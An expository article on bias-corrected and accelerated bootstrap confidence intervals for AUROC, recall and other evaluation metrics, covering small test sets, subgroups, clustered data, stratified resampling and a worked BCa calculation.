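# BCa bootstrap confidence intervals for AUROC and other metrics in small test sets and subgroups

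## Why a performance figure from a small test set is uncertain

A bootstrap confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows roughly how much chance in sampling the data could have changed it. A computer draws many new data sets from the original data, recalculates the estimate on each, and uses the spread of the results to set the range. Bradley Efron published the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version in 1987. It adjusts the ends of the range for bias and for a spread that changes with the value of the quantity being estimated. People who evaluate machine-learning models use such intervals for accuracy, recall (the share of positive cases that a model finds) and AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases.

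All these figures come from a test set, a collection of cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model. The cases may be X-rays, loan applications or exam questions. Positive cases have the property the model should detect, and negative cases do not. The model gives every case a score, and a good model gives positives higher scores than negatives.

### One test set out of many possible ones

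A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants to know how well it will work on next year's patients, and the patients in the test set matter only as evidence of that. Statisticians therefore treat the test set as a random sample from a population, the much larger collection of cases on which someone might use the model. The population can be imaginary. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the questions in a language-model test come from an infinite, unseen pool of similar questions, and the goal is to estimate the average score over that pool.

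A model's true performance is the figure it would get on the entire population, and the figure on a test set is an estimate of it. A second test set of the same size would give a somewhat different estimate for the same model. Sampling variance measures how much the estimates would vary across such test sets, and its square root is the standard error. Both apply to a single trained model. Training the model again from another random start would add a further source of variation, which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) sets aside as a separate problem.

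NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US standards institute's overview of its guidance on AI evaluation, separates accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for the second are wider because they also have to allow for which questions were included in the benchmark. Subgroup evaluations nearly always concern the second kind of accuracy, since evaluators want to know, for example, how a model performs on elderly patients in general, not just on the eleven in the test set.

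For a simple proportion such as recall, the standard error has a short formula. If the model finds a share $p$ of $n$ positive cases, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the textbook 95% confidence interval runs from $p - 1.96\,\text{SE}$ to $p + 1.96\,\text{SE}$. The width of an interval is the distance between its two limits, and the half-width is half of that. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, works through a recall of 0.88. With 300 positive cases the textbook interval is 0.843 to 0.917. With 30 positive cases it is 0.763 to 0.996. A tenth of the data makes the interval about three times as wide, because width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A reader who sees only "recall 0.88" can't tell these two situations apart, and readers are often in that position: in an informal search of psychology articles that reported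 such metrics for language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose a thousand hospitals each draw a test set from the same population and compute a 95% confidence interval for the same model's recall. If the method works as intended, about 950 of the intervals will contain the true recall. The share of intervals that contain it is the method's coverage. A single hospital cannot tell whether its own interval contains the true recall.

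So coverage describes the method. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace this point to Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals and repeatedly stressed that coverage applies to a long sequence of them. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* likewise distinguishes the random procedure from the observed, fixed interval computed from actual data. It is therefore wrong to read a 95% interval as "There is a 95% chance that the true AUROC lies between 0.81 and 0.93."

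Loose definitions of confidence intervals are common. Anglin describes a confidence interval as a range in which the true rate is likely to fall, and André and colleagues use nearly the same phrase before adding that coverage has no meaning for a single interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, objects to this sort of wording because it assigns a likelihood to a fixed number. The mistake does little harm when the method has good coverage, but it does more with small samples, where the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval may be far below 95%.

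Greenland and colleagues offer a safer way to read a single interval, as a range of values more compatible with the data than the values outside it, provided that all the assumptions hold. That condition matters because even methods that assume no particular shape for the data still assume random sampling. A test set from one city hospital is not a random sample of the country's patients, and textbook intervals do not account for this.

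### AUROC on thirteen cases

Unlike recall, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off, the score above which the model's user treats a case as positive. The curve plots the share of positives found against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves from high to low. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, whatever the distribution of the scores.

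To estimate it, pair every positive with every negative. A pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two scores tie, and 0 otherwise. With $m$ positives scored $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and $n$ negatives scored $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\widehat{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(x_i, y_j)$$

where $S$ is the 1, ½ or 0. A value of 0.5 means that the scores carry no information about the ranking, and 1 means that every positive outranks every negative.

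Suppose a test set has thirteen cases. The five positives have scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.35. The eight negatives have scores 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Pairing each positive with each negative gives 40 pairs.

| Positive case | Negatives below it | Negatives above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 4 |

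Thirty-six of the 40 pairs are in order, so AUROC is 36/40 = 0.90.

Now change one score, that of the weakest positive, and leave the other twelve cases alone.

| Score of the weakest positive | Pairs in order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 0.775 |
| 0.35 (as observed) | 36 | 0.900 |
| 0.45 | 37 | 0.925 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 0.975 |

With 5 positives and 8 negatives, the AUROC is computed from 40 pairs, and one patient can move it from mediocre to nearly perfect. Each positive is in 8 pairs and can change the AUROC by up to 0.2, while each negative is in 5 pairs and can change it by up to 0.125. Each case in the scarcer class has a larger effect, and the size of that class usually limits how precise an AUROC can be.

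The 40 pairs are not 40 independent observations, because they share cases. If the weakest positive has an unusually low score, several pairs go wrong together. In an example from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, which gives 2,958 pairs and an AUROC of 0.893. The standard error is 0.032 when the calculation accounts for the overlap between pairs. Treating the pairs as 2,958 independent observations in the formula for a simple proportion would give about 0.006, less than a fifth of that.

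### Letting the sample stand in for the population

Collecting a few thousand more test sets would show directly how much an estimate varies, but this is impractical. The bootstrap instead treats the observed cases as the best available estimate of the population and draws new test sets from them. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) calls this substitution of an estimate for something unknown the plug-in principle. Ordinary statistical methods apply the principle to a single number, such as a standard deviation, while the bootstrap applies it to the whole distribution.

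The simplest bootstrap interval is the percentile interval, and it takes four steps.

1. Draw a new data set of the original size from the observed cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear twice or more and others not at all. This is a resample.
2. Compute the metric on the resample. The result is a replicate.
3. Repeat many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the replicates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval.

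On the thirteen cases, one resample might contain the positives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.35 and the negatives 0.65, 0.65, 0.5, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Thirty-two of its 40 pairs are in order, so this replicate is 0.80. Another resample might miss both 0.6 and 0.35 among the positives, and then its replicate is 1.00. (Both examples keep five positives and eight negatives in each resample. Drawing all thirteen cases together is an alternative, with consequences of its own.)

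The data set is small enough to calculate the probability of every possible replicate exactly. About 18% of all resamples have an AUROC of exactly 1.00, so the upper limit of the percentile interval is 1.00. About 2.5% have an AUROC of 0.675 or less. Because 2.5% is also the cutoff for the lower limit, one run of 10,000 resamples may give a lower limit of 0.675 and the next 0.70. Either way, the interval is about 0.3 wide. An AUROC of 0.90 on thirteen cases is compatible with both a model that ranks almost perfectly and one that most users would reject.

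The bootstrap can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the five positives happen to be unusually easy, the positives in every resample will be easy too. Hesterberg points out that the replicates centre on the observed figure, here 0.90, not the true value, so more resamples don't improve the estimate. They do make the interval's limits vary less from run to run, and Hesterberg recommends 10,000 where accuracy matters and regards 1,000 as enough for rough work. Replicates also tend to spread too little in small samples. For an average over $n$ cases, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, or about 11% for five cases.

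Coverage can fall far below the nominal 0.95 in a small test set. With a cut-off of 0.55 the model finds four of the five positives, a recall of 0.80. Suppose that 0.80 is also the true recall in the population. The model would then find all five positives in 33% of test sets with five positives. Every resample of such a test set has a recall of 1, so the percentile interval shrinks to the single point 1.00, which looks perfectly precise but misses the true value. The interval also misses in the rare test sets where the model finds one positive or none, so its coverage is 0.67. BCa shifts the percentiles to improve coverage when the bootstrap distribution is skewed, but no shift helps when all the replicates are identical.

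Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where the standard-error formula is enough, and would reserve it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. That seems right for accuracy on 5,000 questions. AUROC is less simple because it is an average over overlapping pairs. Formulas for its standard error exist, but their approximations are weakest on small test sets.

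### Small groups inside large test sets

A subgroup is the part of a test set that shares an attribute, such as an age band, a language or a hospital. A subgroup evaluation scores each subgroup separately to find out whether a good overall figure hides poor performance in one of them. In a typical example, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) computed accuracy, sensitivity (another name for recall), specificity (the share of negatives that the model correctly identifies) and AUROC within each subgroup. It put a percentile interval from 1,000 resamples around each AUROC, then compared each subgroup with all the remaining cases.

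The confidence interval for a subgroup depends on the cases in that subgroup, however large the rest of the test set is, and the number of cases falls quickly as subgroups get narrower. If 5% of 10,000 patients have the disease, the test set has 500 positives, which is a comfortable number. A minority that makes up 2% of the patients has 200 people and, at the same disease rate, 10 positives. An age band containing a tenth of that minority would have one positive.

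*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a rough ceiling for the standard error of AUROC, $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller class. The ceiling is 0.022 for all 500 positives and 0.158 for the minority group's 10, about seven times as high. The actual standard error depends on both class sizes and on the scores, and is well below the ceiling for a good model, but the ratio gives a fair idea of how much precision is lost.

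*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) shows how uncertain a performance figure can be for a small subgroup. Its data set has 599 labelled heart ultrasound scans, 505 from white patients and 27 from Black patients. The three predefined test sets have about 120 scans each, of which five, four and four are from Black patients. The paper evaluates a model that grades aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The metric is balanced accuracy, the percentage of scans graded correctly, calculated for each of the three grades and then averaged. For white patients, the model scored 74, 71 and 77 on the three test sets, with an interval from 63 to 84. For Black patients, it scored 33, 83 and 67, with an interval from 0 to 100, the metric's full range.

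## Choosing what to resample

The bootstrap imitates the collection of a new test set, so its draws have to follow the steps that produced the real one. The four-step recipe for the percentile interval draws one case at a time, which suits a test set built by picking single cases from the population. Many test sets are built differently. For example, a hospital may take several X-rays of each patient, or an evaluator may collect five answers to each of a hundred prompts. In *ClusterBootstrap*, a description of software for grouped data, Deen and de Rooij (2019) explain that they draw whole people instead of single measurements to match how the data were collected.

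### Which population the result is about

The bootstrap imitates collecting a new test set, so the choice of what to resample depends on what a new test set would contain. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. NIST's distinction between a fixed benchmark and the wider universe of questions applies here. A model's answers vary between runs in either case, but the choice of problems adds uncertainty only when the goal is to predict scores on other problems of this kind, rather than to estimate the long-run score on these 99.

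Pooling all 495 answers per model and treating them as independent gives intervals of the wrong width. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set of 99 problems. In simulated data modelled on three of the systems, it contained the true score over all such problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

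Anglin poses the same choice for text classifiers. If a classifier will only label texts by people already in the collection, how it performs on those people's texts is part of what the user wants to measure. If it will also label texts by new people, the interval has to account for which people happened to be in the test set. Literature screening is an example of the first case, because researchers check a model on a random subset of abstracts and then decide whether to trust it with the rest. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) asks anyone who reports an interval to state which population it applies to.

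### Finding the independent unit

The unit to resample is whatever was drawn independently from the target population. The chest X-ray test set in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) includes 2,180 images from 552 Hispanic or Latino patients, about four each. Images of the same patient share anatomy and disease, so a model that misreads one is more likely to misread another. The 2,180 images therefore provide less evidence than images from 2,180 separate patients would, though usually more than a single image from each of the 552 patients.

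The design effect says how much less. It is the factor by which grouping multiplies the sampling variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent cases:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(k-1)$$

$k$ is the number of cases per unit, and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same unit, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between units. Grouping doesn't reduce precision if $\rho$ is 0, and if $\rho$ is 1, every further case from the same unit is a copy of the first.

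If 50 people each wrote 30 texts and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 0.1 \times 29 = 3.9$. The 1,500 texts then have an effective sample size of about 385, and a correct interval is about twice as wide as one that treats the texts as independent. Collecting more texts from the same people helps little, because the effective sample size can't exceed $50/0.1 = 500$ however many texts they write. With 15 texts from each of 100 people, the total is still 1,500 but the effective sample size is 625.

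$\rho$ is rarely known in advance and varies a great deal. For repeated answers to one programming problem, Zhou and colleagues measured values from 0.59 to 0.95. On reading-comprehension tests, where several questions concern one passage, Miller found that the standard error that allows for this grouping was 3.05 times the one that ignores it on DROP, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H.

The analysis can also create repeats. *Machine-Learning-Assisted Risk Stratification for Tuberculosis Infection in High-Risk Groups Receiving Immunosuppressive Therapy* used repeated cross-validation, which splits the data many times and so produces several predictions for every participant. Resampling participants instead of predictions made the AUROC intervals about 2.6 times as wide. If the analysts had resampled predictions, they could have made the intervals as narrow as they liked by repeating the cross-validation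 more often.

Sometimes the records don't identify the unit to resample. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) used 681 colonoscopy images, some of them frames from the same video. It grouped them into 273 probable video sequences using only the images, then repeated the bootstrap on the sequences as a check, which is a sensible fallback. If the two intervals differ much, the one based on the larger units is safer to report.

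### The cluster bootstrap and the hierarchical bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap draws whole units.

1. List the $K$ units, for example the patients.
2. Draw $K$ units with replacement.
3. Put every case of each drawn unit into the resample. A unit drawn twice contributes all its cases twice.
4. Compute the metric, repeat many times, and form the interval from the replicates as before.

In step 3, the hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the cases within each drawn unit, taking as many cases as the unit has, with replacement. Suppose patient A has four images, B has two and C has three, and the draw of patients gives B, B and C. The cluster resample then contains both of B's images twice and all three of C's once, seven images in total. The hierarchical resample also contains seven images, but it might include B's first image three times, B's second once and C's third three times.

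The hierarchical bootstrap counts some of the noise twice. A patient's average over a few images already depends on which images the hospital happened to take, and the cluster bootstrap captures that variation when it draws the patient. Drawing images again within each patient adds most of it a second time. Zhou and colleagues calculate the excess variance, which is negligible when patients differ a lot from one another and largest when they don't differ at all. In that case, with $k$ images per patient, the variance is too large by a factor of $1 + (k-1)/k$, so with six images per patient the interval is 1.35 times as wide as it should be.

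For grouped data, the acceleration in a BCa interval also needs to be calculated differently. It comes from repeatedly leaving out part of the data and recomputing the metric, and Deen and de Rooij leave out all of one person's measurements each time.

### How much coverage the choice of unit costs

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested all three ways of resampling on AUROC. They started with 364 readings from 72 pigs, taken with a blood test for antibodies to a pig virus. They then simulated studies of 100 pigs with six readings each, in which 40 pigs stayed negative and 60 had one negative reading followed by five positive ones. Each row of the table gives coverage and average interval width over 2,000 simulated studies, with a true AUROC of 0.911.

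| Share of variance due to the pig | Single readings resampled | Cluster bootstrap | Hierarchical bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94%, width 0.045 | 94%, width 0.045 | 99%, width 0.061 |
| 45% | 82%, width 0.044 | 94%, width 0.065 | 96%, width 0.074 |
| 98% | 63%, width 0.044 | 94%, width 0.094 | 95%, width 0.097 |

The ordinary bootstrap gives the same width in every row because it ignores which readings come from the same pig. Its coverage was 63% to 82% whenever pigs differed substantially, including in simulations with a lower AUROC. In the top row, where pigs hardly differ, the hierarchical interval is 1.35 times as wide as the cluster interval, which matches the excess expected from double counting.

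The ordinary bootstrap did even worse when each pig kept one status for all six readings, with coverage as low as 55%. A pig with generally high readings raises the scores of both classes if it contributes both positives and negatives, and the two effects partly cancel in the ranking. They don't cancel if it contributes only positives. Most medical subgroup analyses resemble the one-status case, because each patient either has the disease or does not.

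On the real pig data, the cluster interval was no wider than the ordinary one (0.041 against 0.042). The simulations only roughly resembled those data, which had an AUROC of 0.958. The effect of ignoring repeats therefore varies between data sets, and similar intervals on one data set don't show that ignoring repeats is harmless in general.

Anglin studied a proportion, such as recall, with far fewer units. The simulated population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied from person to person, giving a $\rho$ of about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, 1,000 for each number of people, with about 3 or 30 texts per person.

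With 30 texts per person, a standard formula interval that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time. The design effect of 4.2 predicts nearly the same coverage, because the interval extends only $1.96/\sqrt{4.2} \approx 0.96$ true standard errors to either side, and 66% of a normal distribution lies within that distance. The cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 0.95 either, and it stayed below 0.90 with fewer than 20 people. Anglin then added an invented person with one correct and one incorrect text to the sample before resampling, which keeps the interval from collapsing when nearly every answer is right. With this addition and 20 people, coverage was 0.917 for the cluster bootstrap and 0.947 for the hierarchical bootstrap.

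With about 3 texts per cluster, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage averaged about 0.92, even with its own version of the correction. The corrected cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed close to 0.95, and the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary.

Pang and colleagues lean towards the cluster bootstrap because its intervals are narrower, while Anglin prefers the hierarchical bootstrap at 30 texts per person. The number of units probably explains the difference. With few units, the replicates vary too little, and the hierarchical bootstrap's double counting happens to compensate. With 20 people and 30 texts each, it widens the interval by about 10%, roughly the amount needed. With 100 pigs, the shortfall was small. The cluster bootstrap is therefore a reasonable default with a hundred or more units, and the hierarchical bootstrap is safer with about 20. With five or ten units,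 neither is very reliable without a correction like Anglin's. Neither study tested a BCa interval on grouped data.

Anglin also shows that how the data were sampled matters more than whether they are grouped. When the simulation drew 1,200 texts directly from the whole population of texts, without first drawing people, intervals that ignored authorship had coverage of about 0.95, even though many authors contributed more than one text. The text was the right unit to resample because the simulation had sampled texts at random.

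### Several answers to one question

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators increasingly ask each question several times. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error across those averages, not across all the answers pooled together. The bootstrap equivalent is to resample questions and keep all the answers to each one, as *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, does with its prompts. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this method's intervals covered the true score over new problems 93.5% to 94.8% of the time, and the hierarchical version's did so 94.9% to 95.6% of the time.

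Repeating each question reduces only the variance that comes from the model answering the same question differently. In Miller's worked example, which assumes that question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, repetition can remove up to two thirds of the variance. Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. Those figures come from one benchmark, with the randomness of the answers set fairly low. Repetition will help more where answers vary more, but adding new questions is the more reliable way to narrow the interval.

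### Positives and negatives, together or separately

AUROC needs at least one positive and one negative. An unstratified bootstrap draws from all the cases together, so the number of positives varies between resamples. With 3 positives among 60 cases, a single draw misses them with probability 57/60, and all 60 draws miss them with probability

$$\left(\frac{57}{60}\right)^{60} \approx 0.046$$

If a test set has 3 positives and 57 negatives, about 4.6% of unstratified bootstrap resamples contain no positive and have no AUROC. A stratified bootstrap avoids this by drawing 3 cases from the positives and 57 from the negatives. The widely used R package pROC, described by Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), stratifies by default. If the user turns stratification off, pROC drops the undefined replicates and prints a warning, according to its manual page *Compute the confidence interval of the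 AUC*.

Discarding resamples without a positive is defensible. A real test set of 60 cases without a positive would have no AUROC to report either, so the remaining replicates represent test sets for which an AUROC exists. Filling the gaps with 0 or 0.5 would be worse, since those values don't reflect the model's performance. But the number of positives still varies among the remaining resamples. Of all resamples, 15% contain exactly one positive and 8% contain six or more. Averaged over the usable resamples, one divided by the number of positives is 0.43, while in the stratified scheme it is always 0.33. If the positives account for nearly all the uncertainty, as they usually do with so few, the unstratified standard error is about 14% larger. The discarded share also grows quickly as positives become rarer, reaching 36% with one positive among 60 cases. Anyone who discards resamples should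 report how many.

How the data were collected again suggests whether to stratify. If a researcher set out to collect 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, the resamples should be stratified to keep those numbers fixed. In a series of consecutive patients, the number of positives was left to chance, and unstratified resampling imitates that. There is still a good case for stratifying with AUROC, because the true AUROC doesn't depend on how common positives are and the analyst knows how many there were. The stratified interval then shows how much the AUROC would vary across test sets with exactly 3 positives and 57 negatives. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, does depend on how common positives are. If their number was left to chance, stratifying removes that source of variation and makes the interval too narrow.

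Stratifying adds no information to the sample. With three positives, for example, there are only ten different resamples of the positives, and on average one draw in nine repeats a single case three times. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on bank loan records with few defaults, warns that bootstrap intervals for AUROC become less reliable with six positives or fewer.

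Stratification and grouping can be combined if every unit belongs to one class. *Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection* resamples normal and abnormal patients separately. Pigs whose status changes have to be resampled whole, because drawing readings by class would separate readings from the same pig. The chance that a resample contains no positives then depends on how many of the units have positives. If 3 of 60 patients supply all 40 positive images, 4.6% of cluster resamples contain no positives.

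### What resampling a test set leaves out

Every scheme above keeps the trained model fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation that comes from retraining. *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability* repeatedly split a set of heart scans into random halves, training on one and testing on the other. With logistic regression, the highest AUROC from any split was 0.833 (interval 0.789 to 0.877) and the lowest was 0.739 (0.687 to 0.792). These extremes overstate the effect of retraining alone, because they come from many splits and the test cases changed along with the training cases. Still, neither interval contains the other split's AUROC. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* covers part of this variation by training each model three times and, for some intervals, resampling the three versions as well, though three versions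 give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Resampling copies wrong labels unchanged, so it cannot reveal them. In the thirteen-case example, suppose a doctor mislabelled a negative as the positive with a score of 0.35. Correcting the label leaves four positives and nine negatives, which form 36 pairs, 35 of them in order, so the AUROC is 0.97 instead of 0.90. Automatic grading can also produce wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues note that the website that judged their programs may accept some incorrect ones, an error that their intervals do not account for.

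Resampling also cannot supply cases from a population missing from the test set. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on blood tests from one hospital centre and tested it on two American cohorts. Its predictions transferred best for kidney and metabolic problems and less well for infections. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which resamples 20 invented families of online-fraud scenarios, states that its intervals do not guarantee performance in deployment. This limit matters most for subgroups, because their members often come from few places. All 552 Hispanic or Latino patients in Lotfinia and colleagues' test data came from one of the two hospitals that recorded race. Resampling those patients shows how much the result depends on which of that hospital's patients were in the test set, but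 gives no information about Hispanic or Latino patients elsewhere.

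## Building a BCa interval step by step

A BCa interval uses the same replicates as the percentile interval, but its endpoints are usually percentiles other than the 2.5th and 97.5th. Which percentiles to use depends on two numbers. The bias correction, $z_0$, comes from the share of replicates below the original estimate. The acceleration, $a$, measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes.

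### The algorithm

In the steps below, $\theta$ is the true value of the metric, $\hat\theta$ is the estimate from the test set, $n$ is the number of cases and $B$ is the number of replicates. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share back to a value of $z$. We write $z^{(\alpha)}$ for $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, so $z^{(0.025)} = -1.96$ and $z^{(0.975)} = 1.96$. The six steps for a 95% interval follow the method in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996), except that step 3 counts ties as half.

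1. Compute $\hat\theta$ on the test set.
2. Draw $B$ resamples and compute the replicates $\hat\theta^*_1, \dots, \hat\theta^*_B$.
3. Count the replicates below the estimate, add half of those equal to it, and convert the share:

$$z_0 = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\#\{\hat\theta^*_b < \hat\theta\} + \tfrac12\,\#\{\hat\theta^*_b = \hat\theta\}}{B}\right)$$

4. Leave out one case at a time, a procedure known as the jackknife. Let $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ be the metric without case $i$, and $\hat\theta_{(\cdot)}$ the average of these $n$ values. Then

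$$U_i = (n-1)\left(\hat\theta_{(\cdot)} - \hat\theta_{(i)}\right), \qquad a = \frac{\sum_i U_i^3}{6\left(\sum_i U_i^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

5. Compute the adjusted percentile for $\alpha = 0.025$ and again for $\alpha = 0.975$:

$$\alpha_{\text{adj}} = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z^{(\alpha)}}{1 - a\,(z_0 + z^{(\alpha)})}\right)$$

6. Sort the replicates and read off the values at the two adjusted percentiles. These are the limits.

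If $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, step 5 returns 0.025 and 0.975, and the result is the ordinary percentile interval.

Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and its predictions for five test patients are off by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 days. The metric is the average error, 4 days. Five cases are far too few for a dependable interval, but they let us work through every step by hand.

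| Error (days) | Average without this patient | $U_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | −3 |
| 2 | 4.50 | −2 |
| 3 | 4.25 | −1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 6 |

The cubes of the $U_i$ add up to 180 and the squares to 50, so $a = 180/(6 \times 50^{3/2}) = 0.085$. There are only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ equally likely resamples, so we can compute $z_0$ from all of them instead of drawing at random. The average is below 4 days in 1,553 of them and exactly 4 days in 221. The share in step 3 is therefore $(1{,}553 + 110.5)/3{,}125 = 0.532$, and $z_0 = 0.081$.

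Step 5 gives 0.062 and 0.995. The BCa interval runs from 2.0 to 8.2 days, compared with 1.8 to 7.2 for the percentile interval. Both limits move up because the average depends heavily on the one patient with a 10-day error. Another sample of five patients could easily include no one like that, and its average and spread would then both be too small. The upper limit is higher to allow for this.

The formula in step 4 always gives an acceleration $a$ between $-1/6$ and $1/6$, however skewed the data are, so a program that prints a jackknife acceleration of 0.4 has a bug. With $z_0 = 0$, an acceleration of 1/6 would move the two percentiles to about 7.0% and 99.8%.

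Two published formulas can mislead anyone who codes these steps. Efron and Narasimhan, in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, subtract the leave-one-out values in the opposite order, so copying their formula as printed flips the sign of $a$. The online guide to their R package, bcaboot, prints $\Phi$ in the formula for $z_0$ where $\Phi^{-1}$ belongs. Checking that $a$ is positive for the average of data with a long right tail, like the five errors above, catches the sign error.

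### Where the formula comes from

The expression in step 5 looks arbitrary, but it follows from one assumption. Suppose that some increasing function $m$ converts the metric to a scale on which the estimate has a normal distribution. Write $\phi = m(\theta)$ for the true value on that scale and $\hat\phi = m(\hat\theta)$ for the estimate. DiCiccio and Efron assume that

$$\hat\phi \sim N\left(\phi - z_0\sigma_\phi,\ \sigma_\phi^2\right), \qquad \sigma_\phi = 1 + a\phi$$

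The estimate falls $z_0$ standard errors too low on average, and the standard error changes by $a$ for each unit of $\phi$. The textbook interval is much stricter and assumes that no transformation is needed, that there is no bias, and that the standard error is constant.

Under the assumption, $\hat\phi = \phi + \sigma_\phi(Z - z_0)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Multiplying by $a$ and adding 1 gives

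$$1 + a\hat\phi = (1 + a\phi)\,\bigl(1 + a(Z - z_0)\bigr)$$

Sampling error now appears only as a multiplier, and its distribution doesn't depend on the true value. That makes it possible to solve for $\phi$. Since $Z$ exceeds $-z^{(\alpha)}$ with probability $\alpha$, the true value lies below the following limit with probability $\alpha$:

$$\phi_\alpha = \hat\phi + \sigma_{\hat\phi}\,\frac{z_0 + z^{(\alpha)}}{1 - a\,(z_0 + z^{(\alpha)})}$$

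This limit is still on an unknown scale, but we can use the replicates to get around that. In the bootstrap the estimate stands in for the truth, so the replicates on the $\phi$ scale are normal around $\hat\phi - z_0\sigma_{\hat\phi}$ with standard error $\sigma_{\hat\phi}$. The share of them below any point $c$ is $\Phi\bigl(z_0 + (c - \hat\phi)/\sigma_{\hat\phi}\bigr)$. Setting $c = \phi_\alpha$ gives the formula in step 5. At $c = \hat\phi$ the share is $\Phi(z_0)$, so step 3 can recover $z_0$ by counting the replicates below the estimate.

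The calculation no longer involves $m$, because an increasing function preserves the order of the replicates. If 6.2% of them lie below the lower limit on the $\phi$ scale, the same 6.2% lie below the corresponding limit in days. The analyst therefore does not have to find $m$, although the method assumes that it exists, at least approximately.

The derivation also shows why $z_0$ appears twice. With $a = 0$, the formula reduces to $\Phi(2z_0 + z^{(\alpha)})$. One $z_0$ corrects for the estimate being too low, and the other corrects for the replicates being too low relative to the estimate.

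The acceleration $a$ corrects for a standard error that changes with the parameter's value. If $a = 0.105$, the standard error at a point 1.645 standard errors above the estimate is 1.173 times as large as it is at the estimate. DiCiccio and Efron therefore calculate that the point is only $1.645/1.173 = 1.40$ standard errors away, using the standard error at that point. An upper limit that ignores this change is too low.

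The skewness of the leave-one-out values indicates how the standard error changes with the estimate. $U_i$ approximates how strongly case $i$ pulls on the metric, and for a plain average it is the difference between the case's value and the average. When those differences have a long right tail, samples with a high average also tend to have a large spread, so the standard error rises with the estimate. For an average of $n$ values with skewness $\gamma$, the standard error rises by a fraction $\gamma/(2\sqrt n)$ for each standard error that the average rises. The transformation to a normal scale removes $\gamma/(3\sqrt n)$ of that, leaving $\gamma/(6\sqrt n)$, the formula in step 4.

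### Changing the scale of the metric

An analyst who wants an interval for the logarithm of an error, or for an AUROC expressed as log-odds, can convert the BCa limits directly, because increasing functions preserve the order of the bootstrap estimates. Textbook intervals lack this property. For a correlation coefficient, they are much more accurate on a particular transformed scale, which the analyst has to know.

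DiCiccio and Efron compare intervals using blood counts from 20 HIV-positive patients. The correlation between the counts before and after a year of treatment was 0.723. Assuming normal data, the exact 90% interval is 0.47 to 0.86. A BCa interval under the same assumption matches it to two decimals with no transformation, while the textbook interval is 0.55 to 0.90.

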